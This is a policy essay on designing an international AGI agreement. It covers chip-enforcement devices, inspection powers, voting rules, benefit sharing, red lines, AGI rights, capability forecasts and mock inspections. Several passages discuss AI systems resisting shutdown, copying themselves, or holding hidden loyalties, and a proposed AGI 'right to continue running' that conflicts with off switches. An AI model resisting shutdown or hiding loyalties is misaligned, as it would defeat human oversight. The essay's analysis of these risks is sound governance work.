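The more powerful an agreement's enforcement tools are, the more tempting it is to use them beyond their original purpose. If nearly all AI chips had devices that monitor or block their use, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes, even the strongest states couldn't easily abandon an international AI agreement alone, so smaller states could trust their promises. But the devices would also make it hard for states to leave an agreement that had become oppressive. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible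 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), recommends using the devices only against genuine threats to international security and only on specialised AI chips, never on people's phones. It also recommends writing these limits into national laws or constitutions.

Devices that only report what a chip has done are much less dangerous than devices that can block it, because a corrupt official could use them to get information but not to shut the chip down. This is a good reason to start with reporting and allow blocking only if reporting proves too slow.

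#### Dividing the powers

Inspectors should establish the facts, and someone else should decide on the penalty. An inspector who could also impose sanctions could demand favours from a company in return for a clean report. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) applies a similar idea inside a single project, where one team would manage the risks and another would measure them. The project would also plan in advance for an attempted power grab by insiders. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, any member of the Executive Council can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. At first, this veto would protect only the United States and China from abuse.

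Decisions take longer when powers are separated, so the head of the inspectorate still needs the power to order an emergency shutdown. The order could lapse after 14 days unless a court or council confirmed it. If the court later found no good reason for the order, the agreement could provide for compensation from a common fund.

Courts have restrained international bodies. The EU froze a Saudi businessman's assets on the UN's instructions, and in 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the freeze because he had had no chance to answer the evidence against him. The next year, the UN created an ombudsperson for such cases. An AGI company or a small state should have at least this much protection, and the judges should be able to see secret evidence.

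Limits on data use are just as important, because inspectors would learn what every developer was working on. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on its government. Such a case gives other states a good excuse to refuse entry. The agreement should forbid the use of inspection records for trade, espionage or ordinary policing, and require that they be deleted after a fixed period and that everyone who opens them be logged.

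#### Ending the arrangement on a fixed date

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless members renew it. Forethought recommends an explicitly temporary structure for a joint project, because people will probably design better institutions once they have had more time to think and help from AGI. Its draft requires a permanent arrangement within five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever comes first.

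By Forethought's own argument, five years after AGI may be much too late. A board that gained control of the world in the second year would have no reason to negotiate in the fifth. The deadline should depend on an earlier event, such as AI doing a third of the project's research. Lawmakers also tend to extend sunset clauses. The US Congress set a four-year limit on some of the surveillance powers it granted in 2001, then kept renewing them, with one short gap, until 2020.

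Abuse usually leaves traces in the records before anyone proves it. For example, inspectors may visit rivals of the leading states much more often than their allies, members may renew the same emergency power every year without debate, or a company may learn its competitor's plans soon after an inspection. An office that reports to the smaller members and has access to the records could look for these patterns.

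### Who can block a decision

The voting rule determines whom the agreement can be used against. Suppose it has 100 member states in four blocs, each of which votes together:

- the United States, with 75% of the computing power
- China, with 15%
- 38 other wealthy states, with 7% between them
- 60 poorer states, with 3%

The American and Chinese figures match their shares of the world's largest AI clusters, while the rest are invented.

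| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Which blocs can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote, simple majority | The poorer states alone | The poorer states |
| One state, one vote, two-thirds majority | The poorer states with seven others | The poorer states, the wealthy states |
| Votes by computing power, simple majority | The United States alone | The United States |
| Double majority: over half of states and over half of computing power | The United States with 50 others | The United States, the poorer states |
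| Double majority, but with over 85% of computing power | The United States and China with 49 others | The United States, China, the poorer states |

If each country has one vote, 60 countries with 3% of the computing power could order the other 97% to shut down. The United States would either refuse to join or ignore the order. If votes depend on computing power, the United States decides alone, even under a two-thirds rule. A double majority requires support from both most countries and the holders of most computing power, but China has no veto until the computing-power threshold rises above 85%. Each extra veto makes abuse harder but also makes it easier for one bloc to prevent a necessary decision.

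A UN vote in November 2026 shows how voting by state works in practice. A General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The resolution warns against a monopoly on AI by a few companies and states, calls for wider access for developing countries, and excludes military uses. Western states objected mainly to its passages on sharing technology. It won 58% of the votes, excluding abstentions, so it would have failed under a two-thirds rule. A Chinese resolution that also called for help for developing countries had the support of 140 states in 2024, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Wider access is therefore a popular aim, but the sponsor and the wording can still divide the Assembly,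 and neither resolution redistributed any chips.

Weighting votes by current computing power would also reward states for building more data centres, which would encourage the race the agreement is meant to slow. If votes were weighted by population, countries might later gain votes by creating digital citizens or using robots to raise children. Forethought therefore prefers to fix each country's weight in advance, though it acknowledges that fixed weights could eventually become very unfair. Counting states could leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but has no seat at the UN.

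#### A project in which one country has 52%

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed voting design. The nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States holds 52% of the shares, the other founders together hold 15%, states in good standing share 10%, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. Votes are proportional to shares, so the United States can settle ordinary questions alone. Major questions, such as which principles the AI follows and when to release it, need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

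Companies may buy shares but can't vote with them. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, of the votes, just over two thirds. The founders' consent would then be the only check. Forethought's summary includes that check, but the draft treaty text in the appendix mentions only the two thirds of votes. A government that signed the appendix might therefore give the United States control of every major decision.

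Forethought adds physical checks in case the United States breaks the rules. Half of the data centres would be outside American territory, and leaders of every founding state would have access to a kill switch. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and at least six of the nine would have to act together to unlock it. These checks are stronger than a vote because they work even if the majority cheats. They also create new risks. If each of nine leaders had a 1% chance per year of misusing the switch or losing control of it, the chance of this happening at least once would be 1 − 0.99^9, or about 9% a year. Once the founders have unlocked the model to use it, whoever controls the data centre may be able to copy it.

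An agreement should reserve the double majority for the most serious decisions, such as extending an emergency shutdown, widening the mandate or changing the principles an AGI follows.

### Sharing access and benefits

Limits on power do little for people who have none. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the unequal distribution of computing power, data, algorithms and chip manufacturing as a governance problem in itself, and proposes managing these resources by international consensus. According to Xinhua, French President Emmanuel Macron took a more national approach at the UN in September, when he said he wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and the ability to audit AI systems independently. The ability to audit is a good place to start because it lets a country check a foreign system without building a rival one.

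A fair rule for equal access would give members the same conditions of access rather than access to everything, because a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous in any country. A hospital in Ghana should have to pass the same checks as one in Texas, but it should also be charged a price it can afford and be able to appeal if the provider refuses.

Forethought's proposal to share 10% of the equity shows how much the choice of formula affects each country's share. Half of the 10% is divided equally among countries and half by population. Suppose the project earns $1 trillion a year in profit and 190 countries qualify. Each country receives about $263 million, plus $6.10 for each inhabitant. Barbados, with about 280,000 people, gets roughly $950 per person, while India gets about $6.30. If all of the money were divided by population, both would get about $12 per person.

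Investing also wouldn't guarantee a country a seat on the project's board, since only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have one. A country not in good standing would lose its share of the profits and all AI-related trade, and the shareholders would decide which countries were in good standing. They could use that power to punish a country for a UN vote or a fishing dispute. The agreement should therefore list the grounds for losing benefits and let the country appeal to a court.

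### Which values an agreement could require

Even a balanced board has to decide how an AGI should behave. In its fifth question, the Millennium Project asked which values should come first if a treaty needed a ranking. The third column of the table adds what inspectors might check.

| Top priority | Who proposed it | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival | The retired OECD expert | Whether the developer has met the safety standard for extreme risks |
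| Human rights | Juan Del Ser, a Spanish AI researcher | Discrimination, unlawful surveillance and whether victims can appeal |
| Human control | The Russian Academy contributor, who wanted a "red button" | Whether operators can stop the system in a surprise drill |
| Partial explainability | The same contributor | Whether the stated reasons predict what the system does next |
| Compassion | Goertzel | Very little, except in specific cases such as the treatment of patients |
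| Freedom from government regulation | David Kelley of the AGI Laboratory | Nothing, since inspections would violate it |

The Russian contributor chose explainability and the red button because people can interpret other values in too many ways. That is a strong practical argument, but both are tools, and a dictator could have an AGI that explained itself well and stopped on command. Goertzel saw little point in lists of values because the companies and governments in control would publish fine principles and then direct their systems to serve their own interests.

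A strict ranking also has extreme consequences. If survival always comes before privacy, a government would have to monitor every phone on Earth if that cut the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9999%. If privacy always comes first, inspectors couldn't search a laboratory that was about to release a pathogen. Most people would accept some trade between the two, which a strict ranking doesn't allow.

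Voting may not produce a ranking either. Suppose one bloc ranks safety first, freedom second, and equality third. A second bloc's order is freedom, equality, safety, and a third's is equality, safety, freedom. Two of the three blocs then put safety above freedom, two put freedom above equality, and two put equality above safety. The majority's preferences go in a circle, so whoever decides the order of the votes can determine the winner. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

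The internet pioneer Vint Cerf suggested ranking risks instead, since a mistake by a medical AI matters more than one by an entertainment AI. Governments already know how to do this, and it fits the tiers of duties in the earlier sections. Ranking risks still depends partly on values, though. Del Ser pointed out that some countries consider video surveillance in public places a risk while others allow it by law.

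Values also change. Gabriel Mukobi, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wanted a minimal set of shared values that could change over time, and gave the example of the years when women couldn't vote. An AGI aligned with the values its overseers held in 1900 would have treated women unjustly.

### Agreeing on what to forbid

States that disagree about values may still agree on what to prohibit. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its signatories include Bengio, Russell and The Millennium Project itself. The *Call* describes such prohibitions as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. It endorses no particular list but gives examples of two kinds.

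Some red lines restrict how people use AI, so a government could not let an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and a company could not deploy a chatbot that passes for a human. Others restrict how the systems behave, for example by forbidding an AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, or one that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of it. The organisers report that the same six risks came up at each of their workshops, including loss of control, offensive hacking and mass manipulation. The workshops probably attracted people who already favoured red lines, so governments may agree less.

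A prohibition has the advantage that parties can support it for different reasons. One state may oppose AI control of nuclear weapons on moral grounds and another because it fears a software fault, but both can sign the same ban. In 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

However, governments can agree on the wording of a red line and still disagree about what it prohibits. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation in 2021 that opposes mass surveillance with AI, yet several of them practise it. The recommendation isn't binding and lets each government decide what counts as mass surveillance. The phrase "without human authorisation" has a similar weakness, because an engineer who clicks "approve" 500 times a day is authorising requests without examining them. A usable red line needs a test with a numerical threshold,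 applied by someone other than the accused.

Governments also disagree about what makes AI dangerous, especially between the richer and poorer parts of the world, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Agreement can take many years. The UN began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013, and Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Guterres was still asking states to start negotiating a binding treaty.

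The campaign was therefore very likely to miss its deadline. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to set red lines before a summit in Geneva in June 2027. These countries would make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. This could influence companies that want to sell there, but not a laboratory that keeps its system for itself.

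None of the campaign's examples limits who may control an AGI. A company could respect them all and still give its chief executive more power than any government. Forethought's draft treaty would fill this gap by requiring that an AI's principles prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. Inspectors could easily check the written principles, but finding a hidden loyalty in the system itself would be much harder, for the same reasons that alignment is hard to verify.

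### Whether AGIs should have rights

An agreement designed to protect people from AGI may eventually have to consider whether AGI needs protection too. The 2023 contributors disagreed sharply about this. Erwu Liu of Tongji University thought rights would be morally necessary if an AGI became conscious. Domingos called the idea ridiculous and compared AI to a Tamagotchi, a toy that acts as if it suffers but has no intelligence. Russell would grant rights only if researchers learned enough about sentience to attribute it to machines confidently, and he opposed giving machines human features that could mislead people.

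The 2023 study asked only whether AGIs should have rights. Glenn had earlier also asked which rights, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, and the answer matters a great deal for a treaty. A ban on causing AGIs needless suffering would hardly affect inspections. A right to continue running would conflict with the off switch, and a right to privacy could keep inspectors out of the system's records. A company might claim such rights on its AGI's behalf to avoid an audit.

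The vote would be the most dangerous right to grant AIs. Goertzel, who favours rights for AIs that can freely enter a social contract, noted that they would soon be the majority of voters because anyone can copy them. In a country with 10 million human voters, a company that ran 11 million copies could win every election. He suggested that humans vote on human issues, AIs on AI issues, and both on shared ones, though somebody would still have to decide which category each issue belonged to.

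Del Ser wanted AGIs to remain property, with the owner accountable for what they do. If the law treated an AGI as a person, its owner could blame the AGI for a disaster, and the AGI might have no money to pay the victims.

The retired OECD expert considered the question less urgent than preventing extinction, but thought that digital minds as conscious as animals should have some rights. A treaty can leave room for such rights. It can exclude votes, property and any exemption from shutdown for now, but require developers to store a stopped system securely instead of deleting it. Storage costs little, and it would let people restart the system if they later learned that it was conscious and found a safe way to run it.

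## Testing the agreement and keeping it up to date

A treaty that postpones the question of AGI rights needs a procedure for settling it later. Its thresholds, tests and lists of dangerous skills will also need revising, and advances in AI may make them outdated faster than diplomats usually work.

### How far AI could move during a negotiation

Researchers often describe AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Suppose negotiators begin when AI can do one-hour tasks and finish three years later. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI will by then be able to do tasks that take a person 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, the tasks will take a person about 35 hours, just under one working week.

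The seven-month rate comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which gives a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019. The same data give 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At 89 days, the time horizon would grow about 5,000-fold in three years, so the choice of starting year changes the three-year projection more than a hundredfold.

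These figures illustrate the problem but don't predict how capable AI will be. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and 512 hours is 32 times that limit. METR timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. A correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%.

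Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolating METR's benchmark trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

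Fitting a METR-style curve to those two pairs of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. These times are far below METR's benchmark results, but the horizon still doubles about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's complaint. The calculation is crude, especially at 80%, where it extrapolates well beyond the data. If it is roughly right, AI is improving quickly at work that someone checks afterwards and slowly at work that people can leave to it. A treaty has to keep up with progress on the first kind of work too, because an attacker can tolerate failing half the time.

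### How long treaties took, and how long there may be

The table counts from the start of serious negotiations to the day each treaty took effect.

| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 14 | 8 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | 1997 | 51 | 29 |
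| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol together | 1982 | 1985 and 1987 | 1988 and 1989 | 21 | 12 |
| Montreal Protocol alone | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 6 | 4 |

The Montreal Protocol shows that states can agree on a text in nine months, but they had already spent years negotiating the convention it was based on, only a few companies made the chemicals it restricted, and substitutes were being developed.

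Forecasts for AGI vary too widely to tell whether even that would be fast enough. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would outperform people at every task. For a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

At the other extreme, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This means a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the group had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

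Lifland and colleagues had many reasons for the change. The biggest was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thinks people may be overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50% and advises against any plan that works only if the crucial events come that year, or only if they come later.

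Forecasts can go out of date within weeks. A METR researcher made predictions in January 2026 that looked much too conservative to her a month or two later (Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026)). The agreement's text should therefore do something useful on the day it is signed and still make sense if AGI takes another 20 years.

### Five ways to change the rules

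Treaties already contain several devices for changing rules without starting again.

| Tool | Precedent | Speed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework treaty with technical annexes | Adding Novichok nerve agents to the chemical weapons list | 27 months from the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018 to the new rule | Important rules move into annexes that no parliament votes on |
| Decision by qualified majority | Faster ozone cuts, 1990 | Nine months from vote to legal effect | An outvoted state may leave |
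| Automatic adjustment | A formula for Atlantic bluefin tuna catches, since 2022 | New limits every three years | Bad data changes the law |
| Emergency powers that lapse | Temporary recommendations of the World Health Organization (WHO) | Days | Officials renew them out of habit |
| Scheduled review | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences | Every five years | Stalemate, as in 2015 and 2022 |

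The ozone treaty lets its members tighten existing limits more easily than they can add new ones. At a meeting in London in June 1990, they did both. They sped up the cuts for chemicals already on the list through an "adjustment", which two thirds of the members can adopt if they include majorities of both developed and developing countries. By March 1991 the adjustment bound every member, including any that had voted against it. Adding new chemicals required an amendment, which took effect in August 1992 and bound only the states that had ratified it. An AGI treaty could likewise let a qualified majority change a number, such as a compute threshold, but require ratification for a new kind of duty.

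Automatic adjustment avoids the vote. For bluefin tuna, governments agreed on a formula that turns survey data into a catch limit, and they restricted how far the limit may move at once. A formula for AI would have to rely on worse data. Suppose a treaty applied strict duties above a 16-hour time horizon and a model was measured at 18 hours. A correction of 20%, like the largest in METR's revision, would put it at 14.4 hours and release its developer from those duties. The formula therefore needs a limit on each adjustment, and someone with authority to suspend it when the measurement looks wrong.

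Emergency powers are the only tool in the table that works within days. On 30 January 2020, the WHO's head declared COVID-19 an international emergency, a week after his advisers had split on whether to do so. His emergency recommendations expire after three months unless he renews them, and he kept the emergency going until May 2023. Each renewal may have been justified, but, as with the American surveillance powers of 2001, the expiry date alone didn't force anyone to stop. A court or council should therefore have to confirm any extension.

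Scheduled reviews are too slow to be the main tool, since a five-year interval allows 15 doublings at the four-month rate. They suit rules that should change slowly, such as who has a vote.

A sixth device is provisional application, which lets states apply a treaty after signing it, while they wait for ratification. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, signed in October 1947, applied provisionally from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The drawback was that any member could leave on 60 days' notice. That seems acceptable for chip declarations and incident reports, because a state that left would at least reveal its intentions.

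### Why agility and predictability conflict

In the Millennium Project's survey, 56% of respondents gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to a governance system agile enough to anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI, and 57% gave the same ratings to requiring compliance with a possible UN convention. These goals conflict, since much of a convention's value comes from its stability.

Suppose a developer starts a six-month training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP when the limit is 5 × 10^25. Two months later, a council lowers the limit to 3 × 10^25. If the developer has to stop, it loses what it has spent on the run, and the next company will hesitate to invest. If runs in progress are allowed to finish, developers will rush to start one just before the council meets. One compromise is to exempt only runs that developers registered before the council published its proposal, and to let the emergency power override the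 exemption.

States have a similar worry, because a government may ratify one limit and later be bound by another. Frequent changes also help violators, who can claim to have followed last month's limit. The parties can reduce the conflict by fixing the procedure for changing the limits but not the limits themselves. Central banks do something similar when they publish the dates of their meetings years ahead but not the interest rates they will set.

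In 2023, the experts disagreed about who should make the changes. Stuart Russell wanted a regulatory agency with technical expertise and the power to make rules itself. An anonymous contributor from a Chinese technology association preferred to let companies try different paths and to intervene once misuse had serious consequences. That approach is flexible, but it fails if the first serious consequence is irreversible. The retired OECD expert remarked that the best way to keep governance flexible is to make sure humans are still alive to adjust it.

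His remark suggests treating the tightening and loosening of rules differently. If the council tightens a rule by mistake, it loses some months of progress but can reverse the decision, whereas it may not get the chance to reverse a mistaken loosening. A quick vote could therefore be enough to tighten a rule, with a double majority needed to loosen it. The danger is that a series of hasty votes could add up to a ban that nobody chose. Letting each quick tightening lapse after a year unless a double majority confirms it would remove most of that danger.

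### What states can try out before they sign

If states sign an agreement before deciding how to check compliance, they may never agree on a method. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without an inspection system, and talks on adding one collapsed in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention was better prepared. During its negotiation in the late 1980s, governments ran trial inspections at their own chemical plants and reported the results to the talks in Geneva.

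Question 12 of the 2023 study was about which trials could inform an AGI treaty. A contributor from a Chinese institute of international relations suggested copying the Tallinn Manual, in which independent experts set out how international law applies to cyber warfare. Such a manual gives diplomats a text to argue over, but doesn't show whether its rules work. Yudong Yang of Alibaba supported trials but doubted that results from one area would apply to AGI as a whole, which is a reason to test individual treaty clauses.

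#### Mock inspections

The closest thing so far to a trial inspection of an AI company took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Four METR researchers examined training data, computing use and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 times, but METR found 1.9 on the company's own index because it could include unreleased models. METR also gave little weight to informal staff polls with answers as high as 12 times. An inspector who relied on interviews might have believed those answers.

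Publication went less well, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. The company said it did so to avoid helping other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics already doubted whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. A treaty could let companies withhold secrets from the public but not from the inspectorate's reviewers, and let someone other than the company decide which details are secret.

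This exercise tested access. It couldn't test detection, because nobody had hidden anything for METR to find.

#### Joint testing

Juan Del Ser proposed a network of supranational laboratories that would test AGI under common protocols. National AI institutes have begun this kind of testing. In 2025 a group led by Singapore published results from tests of models in ten languages. Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check the grading done by AI. A later exercise that year tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking, and found that details such as the number of attempts could change the results. If friendly institutes can get different results from the same model, rivals will too, which is another reason to specify the test set-up in an annex.

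The tests will need constant replacement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. AI can't yet take over writing new tests. When METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agreement should therefore budget for human test designers.

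#### Drills, tabletop exercises and regional pilots

A channel for reporting AI incidents is useful only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary. Nuclear officials practise for emergencies, as in June 2025, when the International Atomic Energy Agency ran a 36-hour exercise with more than 75 countries around a simulated accident at a Romanian power station. A similar drill for AI could begin with an unannounced call at night. Officials on each side would then decide separately which of ten invented incidents they would have to report. If they agreed on only six, the treaty's definition of a reportable incident would need more work.

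In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies and talk through a crisis. The organisers of one such game, Intelligence Rising, reported from 43 sessions over four years that players easily fell into races and that good outcomes usually required cooperation. This is weak evidence about real governments, because a game's designers choose its rules. Games are better at finding loopholes in a draft treaty. Organisers could ask players to do nothing but evade the draft, first in a scenario where AGI arrives in 2027 and then in one where it arrives in 2047. The retired OECD expert also wanted to test whether one person or group could take over the proposed institutions.

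Regional pilots take longer but involve real obligations. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. Neither had yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two or three middle powers with large data centres could do the same for AI, although a pilot among friendly countries would reveal little about how a superpower behaves when it is hiding something.

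### A mock inspection with hidden violations

States can test detection by hiding staged violations for inspectors to find. In 2014, inspectors for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty spent five weeks in Jordan looking for evidence of a simulated nuclear test, although the treaty was not in force. States could run a similar trial for AI.

Two rival states each provide five data centres with about 1,000 advanced chips. For six weeks, each state's inspectors check the other's sites, which makes 60 weekly inspections. A neutral organiser draws lots in secret. In 30 of the 60 cases the host stays honest, and in the other 30 it commits one of three violations, ten times each:

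- it trains a model beyond the trial's limit and records the work as customer service
- it gives inspectors a false record of a permitted training run
- it moves 50 chips to an undeclared building

The trial's limit is 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation reach in about seven hours. The hosts train harmless models, such as weather forecasters. They also plant ten fake trade secrets in their files so the organiser can check afterwards whether any reached the inspectors' government.

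Inspectors pass the test if they find and confirm at least 27 of the 30 violations, each within two weeks of its occurrence, make no more than two false accusations in the 30 honest cases, and leak none of the fake secrets. A team that catches 95% of violations on average would find enough of them about 94% of the time, while a team that catches 75% would do so only about 4% of the time. A team that wrongly accuses 2% of honest hosts on average would stay within the limit on false accusations 98% of the time, compared with about 4% for a team that wrongly accuses 20%.

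The pattern of failure matters more than the total. If inspectors catch all 20 violations inside the data centres but only four of the ten chip transfers, the parties should improve the chip register before they agree on strict training limits. If inspectors catch everything but take a month, the methods work but the decision procedure is too slow. If fake secrets leak, hosts will refuse access in a real inspection, so the drafters should strengthen protection for confidential data before they ask for more access.

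Hosts should be free to adapt from week to week, as real violators would. The trial would probably still be too easy for the inspectors, because they know that violations exist and the hosts have little to lose when caught. Catching 27 of 30 planted violations would give 95% confidence only that the true detection rate is above about 76%. To show a rate above 99%, which an agreement may need if alignment is unsolved, inspectors would have to catch 299 in a row. A trial of this size can therefore show that an inspection system is too weak for a ban, but not that it is strong enough.
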